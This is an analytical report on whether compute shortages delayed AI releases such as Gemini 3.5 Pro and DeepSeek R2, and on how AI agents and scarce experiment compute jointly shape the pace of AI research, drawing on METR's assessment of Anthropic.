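### Telling a capacity limit from a safety limit

A capacity limit restricts how many tokens a lab can sell, while a safety limit restricts who may buy them at any price, so a launch should look different depending on which limit applies.

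| Evidence | If chips are the limit | If safety is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| First users | Those who pay most | Those the lab has vetted |
| Price | High enough to discourage use | Possibly low, since money alone doesn't buy access |
| The same model with stronger safeguards | Just as scarce | Widely available |
| What comes before wider access | New chips or cheaper inference | New safeguards or completed tests |

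The price is the easiest of these to misread. A large model is expensive to run even when the lab has enough chips, so the $125 price for Mythos Preview is compatible with both explanations. A discount is better evidence against a shortage, because a lab short of chips would be trying to reduce demand. Who gets access first can also be misleading, since a lab may vet its customers and then favour the largest accounts among them.

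Dates can show whether a model was waiting for chips or for safeguards only if the two became ready at different times. For Mythos they became ready within weeks of each other, and Anthropic hasn't published when it began using its rented chips or when the safeguards passed their tests. Those two dates would make the dispute about April much easier to settle.

Eight months after restricting Mythos, Anthropic still hasn't opened it to everyone, even though its fleet of chips has grown. This suggests that a lack of chips wasn't the real reason for the restriction. The later Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2 and runs on the same underlying model, but only vetted security teams and life scientists can use it. Anthropic has widened access by approving more organizations, including about 150 in one expansion of Glasswing.

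## Has a shortage of compute delayed the development of flagship models?

Mythos Preview and Gemini 4 Carbon already worked before anyone decided who could use them. A shortage of chips may also delay a lab's next model or prevent the lab from finishing it. The best-known late model of 2026 is Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google promised for June but hadn't released by the time Gemini 4 replaced it in the autumn. Most staff who have talked to reporters blame something other than compute, but the causes they give are hard to separate from a lack of compute.

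### How long a training run takes

The length of a training run depends on how much arithmetic it needs and how fast the chips do it:

training time = total operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of its rated speed that a chip reaches in practice. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data from memory or other chips, and while engineers replace broken parts.

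Suppose a lab trains a model with 10^27 operations on 200,000 chips. Each chip has a rated speed of 2.5×10^15 operations a second, roughly that of an Nvidia Blackwell, and utilisation is 40%. Together the chips perform 2×10^20 operations a second, so the run takes 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. If the lab moves 30% of the chips to serving customers, the run takes about 83 days.

Losing nearly a third of the chips therefore delays the model by 25 days. The lab could instead keep the original date and do only 70% of the training, which would make the model weaker. The delay would reach four months only if the lab took away two thirds of the chips.

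Queues for experiments can cost more time than this. Researchers settle a model's design through experiments before the final run, and they often need one result before they can plan the next test. In the simplest textbook queue, jobs arrive at random, vary randomly in length and run one at a time. The average time from request to result is then:

days per experiment = 1 ÷ (jobs the chips can finish per day − jobs that arrive per day)

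If a cluster can finish one job a day and an average of 0.65 jobs arrive each day, a result takes 2.9 days on average. If the cluster loses 30% of its chips, it can finish only 0.7 jobs a day, and a result takes 20 days. Six experiments run one after another would then take 120 days instead of 17. Delays are smaller in practice, because real clusters run many jobs at once and researchers stop submitting less useful ones when the queue gets long. But a busy cluster has little spare capacity, so even a modest cut can use up most of it.

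Post-training comes near the end of development, so each day spent waiting for chips usually postpones the release by a day. If the result misses its target, the lab has to repeat post-training. Two failed attempts of four weeks each would add 56 days, more than twice the delay that the missing chips caused in the training run. With enough chips, the lab could have tried all three versions at once. When a model is late because it wasn't good enough, a compute shortage may therefore be part of the cause.

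### The missed dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro

Until Gemini 4, Google called its small, fast models Flash and its flagships Pro. It released new Flash models throughout the summer of 2026 while customers waited for a new Pro model.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Google holds its developer conference without releasing 3.5 Pro, and promises it for June |
| 25 June | Press reports move the release to July |
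| Late June | Google updates the training data to improve coding |
| 16 July | Bloomberg reports that the model is months behind schedule |
| 17 July | A leaked release date passes |
| 21 July | Google says that partners are testing 3.5 Pro and that pretraining of Gemini 4 has begun |
| 5 August | Google changes the leadership of DeepMind |
| 3 September | Google's website still lists 3.5 Pro as "coming soon" |
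| 30 September | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon |
| 13 October | Google opens Argon to everyone |

Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, counted three missed deadlines by August. Google set the June date publicly, saying the model "will roll out to everyone next month", as quoted in eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It’s Still Not Here*. The 17 July date came from leaks, according to *突发叫停！Gemini 3.5 Pro难产，谷歌跌入失望陷阱*, published by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. Customers waited about three and a half months for a new flagship, from the end of June to Argon's general release. Google's internal schedule was probably earlier, since employees already considered the model months late in mid-July.

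The first explanation had some connection with compute. *为解决Token消耗短板，谷歌 Gemini 3.5 Pro 推迟至 7 月升级上线* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 环球网, cites a Business Insider report that Google would use the extra weeks to collect feedback and improve the model. The headline describes token consumption as the weakness. A model that needs more tokens for each task also needs more chips to serve the same customers. Google was also working to reduce token use in its smaller models. Its July announcement, *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, emphasized that 3.6 Flash used 17% fewer output tokens than the previous version on one set of tests.

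Accounts conflict on what happened to 3.5 Pro. On 7 August, Kan and colleagues wrote that Google had silently cancelled it, but three days later Nolan quoted a Google spokesperson saying it was in testing. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google had discarded several internal candidates because they didn't improve enough on Flash. By October, The News International's *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026) described the cancellation as a fact, though Google doesn't seem to have announced one. Google may have kept testing the remaining candidates in August and dropped them when Gemini 4 turned out better.

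### What Google's staff blame

Most of the first-hand evidence suggests that weak coding performance delayed Google's next Gemini Pro. The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule* summarizes a Bloomberg report based on interviews with ten current and former employees. The model had fallen short of internal goals for writing code, and one of the employees said new training data had produced disappointing results.

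Three DeepMind engineers also told Nolan that Google had given coding too little priority. One traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and competing with ChatGPT while its rivals improved their coding agents. A DeepMind employee who had worked on training gave a similar account in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). These sources are anonymous, and the same people may have spoken to several reporters. But Google acknowledged to Nolan that it needed to improve at coding and agentic work, which makes their account more credible.

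The Flash models provide some evidence that doesn't depend on anonymous sources. In July, Google reported scores of 37% for 3.5 Flash and 49% for 3.6 Flash on DeepSWE, a test in which agents change existing software. Six weeks later, 3.8 Flash passed about 74% of its runs on a newer version of the test, according to Shao. The scores may not be strictly comparable, but the improvement is large, and Google made it on small models while it was short of compute. This suggests that attention to coding mattered more than the number of chips. The improvement may also explain why Google dropped its Pro candidates, since each new Flash raised the standard that a more expensive model had to meet.

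Google's size also seems to have caused some of the delay. Google Cloud, DeepMind and the Android team were all building coding tools, and some engineers believed people should still write important code themselves. The Chinese site 凤凰网科技, citing Bloomberg in *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), adds that a release had to satisfy several layers of stakeholders while Google built AI into Search, Maps and YouTube. Google was also discussing the model's abilities and safety standards with the US government. Those talks could have delayed a finished model, but they don't explain the poor coding results.

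Departures are a weaker explanation for the original delay. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI in June, after the May conference had passed without the model. John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, left for Anthropic the same week. Losing Shazeer may have made it harder to recover, and some employees also blamed burnout and anger over a military contract. Google denied that low morale had caused the shortfalls. It told Axios that fewer of its AI staff were leaving than a year earlier and that more than 90% of people offered AI jobs accepted them. Those figures don't measure the effect of losing one of the project's few leaders.

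### Did Google sell the chips it needed?

Kan and colleagues make the strongest case that a compute shortage delayed flagship models when they criticize Google for selling TPUs to its rivals. Google had strong commercial reasons for those sales. Kan and colleagues estimate that Gemini had annualized revenue of $12 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while they expect sales of TPU systems to reach about $120 billion by the end of 2027.

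But the chips that SemiAnalysis emphasizes most couldn't have caused the missed June date, because its estimate of direct shipments to Anthropic covers July 2026 to the end of 2027. Only the chips that Google was already renting out could have delayed a model due in June. Its article also calls a lack of conviction Gemini's core problem and criticizes Google's slow, bureaucratic culture. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of chip shipments and AI revenue, so its staff have better data than most commentators, but also a reason to explain events in terms of chips.

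A shortage within Google is easier to connect with the delay. Bloomberg's sources said that engineers often ran into capacity limits when they tried to use AI for their own work. The Wall Street Journal reported that changing a Flash model takes less compute, so several research teams can test different approaches in parallel, while changes to Pro need more resources. Those conditions would probably lead Google to improve Flash quickly and Pro slowly, as it did. Outside developers' use of Google's models also grew from 16 billion to 22 billion tokens a minute in one quarter, and Google told investors that its supply of compute remained constrained.

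Google DeepMind had about a third more computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Google DeepMind may have had to use more of its chips for other products, but the comparison makes it unlikely that total compute was the main cause of any delay to its flagship model.

Google gave coding a low priority, which meant fewer chips as well as fewer people, so the engineers' complaint was partly about compute. Google began to correct this early in 2026 by moving researchers' time and computing resources to coding, according to the Journal. The model still missed its goals in June, which suggests that extra chips couldn't quickly make up for a late start. Google had also paused some research for a large training run in 2024, but there is no evidence that those projects would have improved Gemini's coding two years later.

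A shortage of compute probably contributed to the delay by limiting how many versions of Pro Google could test. It is less likely that more chips alone would have led Google to release the model in June. Google could settle the question by publishing how long Pro experiments waited in the queue during the first half of 2026.

### The Gemini 4 releases

Google announced on 21 July that it had started its "most ambitious pre-training run yet, for Gemini 4". So it found a large block of chips for 3.5 Pro's successor in the same month that 3.5 Pro was supposed to appear. This suggests that Google had enough compute for a final training run, although it may not have had enough to develop both models at full speed.

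*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the first Gemini 4 model 71 days later. With the 200,000 chips in the example above, a run of 10^27 operations would have left only 13 days for post-training and safety tests. If Argon came from the run Google described in July, Google used more chips, trained a smaller model or had started the run well before describing it. Argon may instead have come from an earlier run.

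Carbon followed on 28 October, and Artificial Analysis dated the release of Gemini 4 Neon to 18 November. According to Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*, Google had told investors in July that it would release new models and updates almost monthly, and these dates fit that new plan. A company with that schedule has less reason to keep repairing an old model.

If TPU sales had been the main cause of the delay, the recovery should have been slower, because Google's contracts with Anthropic and Meta were still in force in October and Kan and colleagues expected deliveries to increase. The leadership and the priority given to coding, however, had changed. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that links the release to the period of delays and the leadership change at DeepMind. But the reorganization can't explain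 much of the recovery, since Gemini 4 was already in pretraining when it happened, and Kavukcuoglu, who took over DeepMind's daily operations, had been its chief technology officer.

Google also had more compute by the autumn. Alphabet raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to Aragon, and Broadcom had doubled its TPU shipments in one quarter. Chips from earlier orders would have helped with Gemini 4, but most of the newly announced spending probably came too late for that model.

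The News International reports that Argon's maximum output rose from 64,000 tokens to 1 million, more than a fifteenfold increase per request. This is weak evidence that its developer was not severely short of capacity. Customers pay for those tokens and few will need that many, but a company that could barely serve its existing users would probably not have raised the limit so far.

A compute shortage is still a plausible partial explanation. Google may have had enough chips to finish 3.5 Pro or to start Gemini 4 early, but not both, and chosen Gemini 4. If so, the shortage helped to end 3.5 Pro, but Google's response may have brought Gemini 4 forward.

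### Chinese labs and export controls

Chinese labs can't solve their shortage just by offering more money, because the United States has restricted sales of the most capable accelerators to China since October 2022. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese lab DeepSeek, told the news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

The clearest reported delay is that of DeepSeek's reasoning model R2. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had intended to release it in May. Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, but the training runs kept failing, even with help from Huawei engineers. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

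In the training-time formula, the problem was utilisation more than the number of chips, because a run that keeps crashing makes no progress however many chips it has. The newspaper's sources also said that labelling data had taken longer than expected, so the chips weren't the only cause of the delay. The report relied on anonymous sources, and DeepSeek hadn't announced a date for R2, but the report's technical details make it more convincing than a general complaint about scarce chips.

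A shortage can also make Chinese models weaker without delaying them. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. The company planned to fix this by using more compute for pretraining. A developer has little reason to invent a weakness in its own model, although it is easier for it to blame a lack of compute than its own researchers.

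Customer demand adds to the problem. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in January 2026 that serving customers took most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount of compute to the next generation of research.

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This is a lag in capability, so it includes the effects of talent, data and experience as well as compute. A rough calculation shows how large the effect of compute alone might be. If every lab's compute grows fourfold a year, a lab with r times less compute than the leader reaches the same level after:

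lag in years = log(r) ÷ log(4)

For r = 2 the lag is six months, and for r = 5 it is about 14 months. In a 2025 study of large AI computing clusters, Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its data and China about 15%, a fivefold difference. Chinese labs have therefore stayed closer to American labs than that ratio would predict, presumably by using compute more efficiently and by learning from American models. But national totals are only a rough guide to each lab's compute, and individual labs may differ by more than a factor of five.

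Z.AI's GLM-5.5 may offer a better test than R2. In November it was forecast to slip into 2027, though this was still a prediction in early December. If the model does slip, and Z.AI confirms that it lost access to foreign data centres during training, export controls would be a direct cause of the delay.

### Pauses for security and alignment

OpenAI lost time in the summer of 2026 for reasons unrelated to its chip supply. After a security incident, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. Some work resumed under tighter controls and other work remained on hold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes another pause in training and evaluating the company's most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October.

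The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, the same as the delay from losing 30% of the chips in the training example. They may have delayed releases by less than that, because teams can prepare other parts of a release during a pause, or by more, because teams may need time afterwards to adapt their work to new restrictions.

When the restrictions of 7 August cut Astra-class GPU use by 59.2% in a week, other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, according to OpenAI. The drop doesn't measure how much ordinary development of Astra stopped, because security restrictions had already reduced reinforcement learning and most Astra-class computing since 20 July had gone to testing safety and security improvements.

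Even so, researchers kept running experiments on other models, and some of the results may have helped later versions of Astra. OpenAI argues that debates about the pace of AI should consider where restricted compute goes. A pause that covers only the flagship would therefore slow AI research less than the flagship's delay suggests.

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining from November to January for security and alignment reasons. In the meantime, it can use the chips to serve customers or run experiments, which would make the delay an easier choice for a company short of compute. This doesn't show that a shortage was the real reason, since a lab that only wanted to save chips could have trained a smaller model instead.

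### Late models at labs with plenty of chips

OpenAI fell behind on pretraining even though it had more compute than any other lab in Epoch AI's estimates. Sam Altman told TIME that OpenAI "clearly had some missteps", including in pretraining research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. OpenAI responded in part by combining the product and computing teams behind Codex and ChatGPT. Chief executives rarely blame their own company's research when they could blame a shortage of chips, as Altman had for several product launches.

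Meta announced its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, in April 2025 while it was still in training. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that Meta had moved the release from April to June and then to the autumn or later, because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough to justify releasing it. Meta said it was training Behemoth on 32,000 GPUs, and it expected to have more than 1.3 million by the end of that year. Even if most of those GPUs were used to select posts and advertisements, Meta could have assigned more to Behemoth if a shortage of chips had been the main obstacle. It later moved to a new family of models, Muse.

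Elon Musk, whose schedules are often optimistic, promised Grok 3 for the end of 2024, but xAI released it in February 2025. He then expected Grok 5 by the end of 2025 and later moved it to the first quarter of 2026. Kan and colleagues were still comparing Gemini with Grok 4.5 in August, which suggests that Grok 5 had not been released. The cause of the delay isn't clear. A shortage of compute was probably not the main one, because by May xAI had agreed to rent a whole data centre, Colossus 1, to Anthropic, although the income may have mattered more to xAI than the speed of its own research.

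### How many delays were due to compute

One delay in the table is only a forecast. The last column gives the likely role that a shortage of suitable chips, including any shortage caused by export controls, played in each delay or would play in the forecast one.

| Model or run | Length of delay | Main reported cause | Role of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | 3.5 months until Argon replaced it | Weak coding | Probably contributed |
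| DeepSeek R2 | At least 3 months | Failed training on Huawei chips | Probably the main cause |
| GLM-5.5 | From November into 2027, by one forecast | Restrictions on foreign compute | Main cause if the forecast is right |
| OpenAI's latest models | Pauses of about 25 days in total | Security | None apparent |
| Anthropic's pretraining | 2 months | Security and alignment | Probably none |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Several months, then replaced | Too little improvement | Probably small |
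| Grok 5 | At least 4 months | Unclear | Probably small |

The delay of DeepSeek's R2 is the only one here that had already happened and was probably caused mainly by a compute shortage. Confidence is moderate because the account depends on anonymous sources and DeepSeek also had trouble with its data. A compute shortage likely contributed to the delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro but is unlikely to have been the main cause. The delays at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are not good evidence that any flagship was late because the lab lacked chips to develop it.

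Missed release dates probably understate the effect of the shortage, because labs plan their training runs and release dates around the chips they expect to have. If a lab schedules a model for June that it would have released in March with twice the compute, and meets that date, outsiders see no delay.

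## Does scarce compute slow research when AI does much of the work?

How much a lab loses by planning around too few chips depends on how well other resources can substitute for them. AI agents have made code easy to produce and are starting to do the same for ideas, so a lab now has far more research labour per chip. But finding out which ideas work still requires training models on chips, and the agents need chips too. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes wide disagreement among experts about the result. Some expect AI to improve its own algorithms so fast that several years of progress happen in one. Others expect a speed-up that soon reaches a limit, such as the supply of compute.

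### Labour and compute in one formula

Ryan Greenblatt's formula for the pace of research, used earlier for the toy lab, comes from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

As before, progress means better methods and compute means experiment compute. Labour is measured as a speedup. A value of 4 means that staff with AI get as much done as they would without it if they did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Hiring four times as many people would help less, because they would have to coordinate and wait for each other's results.

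The exponents add up to 1, so multiplying both inputs by the same number multiplies progress by that number too.

| Change | Pace of research |
|---|---|
| Three times the labour, same compute | 1.83 |
| Three times the labour and the compute | 3 |
| Half the compute, same labour | 0.73 |
| Half the compute, 1.76 times the labour | 1 |

A compute shortage never stops research in this model, but it makes each gain in labour worth less. The size of the effect depends on the exponents. Greenblatt also considers exponents of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, as well as the reverse. A lab that lost half its experiment compute could make up for it with 35% more labour if the labour exponent were 0.7, but would need five times as much labour if it were 0.3.

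Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs rather than better methods, and those runs don't speed up just because researchers do. To double the overall pace of progress, research would therefore have to go 2.5 times as fast, which would take about 5.3 times the labour. If the lab also had only half the experiment compute, it would need more than nine times the labour.

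### When agents and experiments share chips

Suppose a lab has 100 units of R&D compute and gives 12 to agents and 88 to experiments. If it doubles the agents' allocation, experiments lose 12 units, and the extra agents have to raise effective labour by 13% to keep research at the same pace, which they probably would. Doubling from 25 units to 50 is harder to justify, because experiments would lose a third of their compute and effective labour would have to rise by 39%.

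Agents can reach that level quickly. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The share must have started below 1%, so the early doublings took almost no compute from experiments, but later ones took much more. Emberson found that agent use at OpenAI had recently been doubling about every month.

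### Can labour replace chips?

Researchers can save some compute by working carefully. They can check code before a long run, stop a failing experiment early, or design a smaller test to answer the same question. But some methods work on small models and fail on large ones, and researchers have to run a large test to find out which.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a lab will use about σ% more chips per researcher. Greenblatt's formula assumes σ = 1. The general version, with labour and compute measured relative to today's amounts, is:

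progress = [0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Kwa (2026) compares inputs with σ = 0 to left and right shoes, since more of one is useless without more of the other, and inputs that replace each other easily to butter and margarine. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input caps progress.

| σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour | Loss from halving compute today | Same loss after labour grows tenfold |
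|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 31% | 47% |
| 1 | 3.5 | no ceiling | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 4.8 | no ceiling | 25% | 12% |

AI labour could make a compute shortage more or less harmful to research, depending on whether σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is below or above 1. If σ is 0.5, a lab that has increased its labour tenfold already has most of the speed-up it can get without more chips, and losing half its compute slows its research much more than it would have before it used AI agents. If σ is 2, agents make the lab less dependent on experiments.

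### Two estimates from the same data

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the labs' mix of researchers and compute changed as relative prices changed. When they counted raw research compute, their estimate of σ was above 1, which implies that labour and compute are substitutes. The estimate fell below 1, implying that they are complements, when Whitfill and Wu accounted for the growing size of frontier models.

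The same data can give a σ above or below 1, depending on whether the quantity measured is compute or experiments. Suppose a hypothetical lab's chips become four times cheaper relative to researchers, and the lab responds by using eight times as much compute per researcher. Compute use changed by more than its relative price, so σ = 1.5. But suppose leading models also grew sixteenfold over the same period, and a useful experiment has to grow with them. Each experiment then costs four times as much relative to a researcher, and the lab can run only half as many per researcher, so σ = 0.5.

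The disagreement is therefore about how large a model researchers need for a useful experiment. If a fixed size is enough, falling chip prices make research steadily easier. If the model has to be close to frontier size, a lab can end up running fewer experiments even as it adds chips. The answer probably varies by topic, since a faster way to run an existing model is easy to test on a few chips, while a change to the model's architecture may need a large training run.

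In their September 2026 review of the evidence, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and list no newer estimate of σ for labour and compute. Kwa, who works at METR, inferred a σ of at least 0.5, but for substitution between coding and the other parts of a researcher's job. Kwa based this on Anthropic's contributors merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If σ were below 0.5, they would have had to write code more than 23 times as fast while spending less than 17% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible. This makes it less likely that thinking and writing hold researchers back completely, but it can't show whether scarce compute does.

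Labs could measure σ directly by giving teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions, such as using AI labour in the experiment, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would need to ask about larger increases to be useful. Doubling labour raises the pace of progress by 46% if σ is 1 and by 38% if it is 0.5, and managers can't tell those apart. Ten times the labour would multiply the pace by 3.5 if σ is 1 and by 2.0 if it is 0.5.

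### Whether faster research can sustain itself

AI that speeds up research helps produce better AI, which speeds up research further. Cunningham and colleagues mainly ask whether this loop could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks. They calculate that each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the loop to keep accelerating. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

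At a return of 9%, a 10% gain in algorithmic efficiency would eventually lead to a further gain of about 6%, then 3.5%, and so on until the gains faded out. The return has been rising, though, and the paper doesn't rule out that it will pass 15% soon. Scarce experiment compute would push the return down, since smarter agents help less when there aren't enough chips to test their ideas.

The 9% figure is rough. The paper gives a second way to estimate the same return, which is to multiply inference's share of all R&D spending, including salaries, by 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, inference would need about half of the R&D budget to reach the 15% threshold. If inference now takes 12% of the budget, which is probably an overestimate, the return is under 4%. The multiplier comes from older models, so this lower estimate doesn't refute the 9%. But the two estimates differ by more than a factor of two,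 so the return is very uncertain.

Agents may also produce bursts of rapid progress that end when the easy improvements run out. Suppose a training method has two parts that each use half of the compute, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55% of what it was, and no further improvement to that part can bring the total below 50%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where checking a result takes few resources, so agents may use up the improvements that need few chips and leave the ones that need many.

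### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how fast research is going is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a small team at the company from 12 August to 29 October, working roughly the hours of two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

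METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

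*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

That conclusion covers experiment compute, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. Extra chips could still be useful to Anthropic. In Greenblatt's formula, compute is never a hard limit, but halving a lab's compute still reduces its pace by 27%. METR was also studying a company that can afford to keep adding chips. A lab that can't raise the money, or can't legally buy the chips, could hit a limit much sooner.

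Outsiders can't check the finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The company also withheld METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have helped separate the effects of better methods from those of more compute. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to say what kinds of evidence were missing. It says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the question.

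### How much faster must the researchers be?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that a doubling of overall progress implies a roughly tenfold gain in labour. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. Her calculation gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so research that goes two to three times as fast needs four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed is higher still. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times, close to her estimate, but people aren't very good at judging their own uplift. In an earlier METR trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

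Other estimates are far lower. Kwa suggested in July that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. In Greenblatt's model, that would speed up overall progress by only 1.4 times. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted an even smaller speed-up for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

Agents improved between July and October and also help with work other than code, so the true uplift may have been well above 2.5 by the time METR finished. Extra experiment compute could also close the gap. If labour and Anthropic's R&D compute both rose to 2.5 times what they would otherwise have been, research would go 2.5 times as fast and overall progress would double.

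### Tadepalli's objection

Tadepalli argues that something like this happened, and that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so each extra chip becomes more valuable to the lab. If more chips are available at a constant price, Greenblatt's formula implies that the lab should increase R&D compute in the same proportion as labour. AI then accounts for 55% of its joint effect with compute, and compute for the other 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute.

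Some of METR's interviews fit this account. One Anthropic researcher, quoted by Barlark, was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code." METR's statement about training compute doesn't contradict it, because a lab can run many more experiments without speeding up the growth of its final training runs.

The weak point is the price of extra compute. Suppose a lab raises its R&D compute by a% for every 1% that AI adds to labour. Then:

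AI's share of the joint effect = 0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.45a)

At a constant price, a is 1 and AI's share is 55%. For the share to reach 80%, a would have to be about 0.3. Barlark reports that this happens in Tadepalli's analysis if the marginal cost of compute rises about 2.5 times with every doubling, which agrees with the formula. A lower elasticity of substitution helps Tadepalli's case, because extra labour then makes chips more valuable. With σ = 0.5 and the same rise in marginal cost, AI's share would be about 73%.

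Rental prices have not risen nearly that steeply. They rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, while Anthropic's spending on compute more than tripled between the first and third quarters. But a lab that can't rent more chips has to divert them from serving customers, and the lost revenue can be far higher than the rent. By the rough calculation from Anthropic's third-quarter accounts, each dollar spent on serving brought in more than $5. If the effective cost of the same compute rose from $1 to $5, that would be enough to restore most of AI's share. So the scarcer compute was at Anthropic, the weaker Tadepalli's objection is.

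Anthropic might also have been slow to reallocate its chips. Barlark reports that Tadepalli finds this unlikely because leading labs think constantly about how to allocate compute and Anthropic had a year to adjust. That seems right, since Anthropic holds daily meetings on the subject.

More compute can explain an acceleration in progress only if compute grew faster than before. Anthropic's R&D compute spending in the first half of 2026 was nearly three times its half-year average for 2025, or about fourfold growth a year. If spending was already growing fourfold in 2024, most of that growth continued the earlier trend and can't explain why progress sped up. Anthropic could largely settle this by publishing its R&D compute, in chip-hours, for each quarter since early 2024.

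METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought more chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra experiments. AI would then have caused both, and METR's 80% could be correct. Tadepalli's split is more useful for predicting what would happen if a regulator limited R&D compute but let researchers keep their AI agents. Tadepalli sees the split as a reason to favour such limits.

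The difference matters for Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, the policy's threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, provided the cause is plausibly AI and not faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said in its amended share-listing filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July.

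### More experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per active researcher in August 2026, but its supply of compute was also growing, so the record doesn't settle whether scarce compute slows research. The measure also counts a ten-minute test the same as a near-rehearsal of a final training run. With agents, small tests take almost no effort to set up, so the count can rise quickly while researchers learn little more. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than its measures of agent use, code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. The number of useful results per chip-hour would be better and more direct evidence of whether agents are getting more research out of scarce compute.

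### Slowing research by moving chips

If research depends on compute, governments or labs could slow it without switching off any chips. Dean and Larsen propose that companies move compute from capabilities research to other uses, mainly serving customers. In their example, the policy cuts capabilities research from 66% of a lab's compute to 20% and raises the share used to serve customers to 51%.

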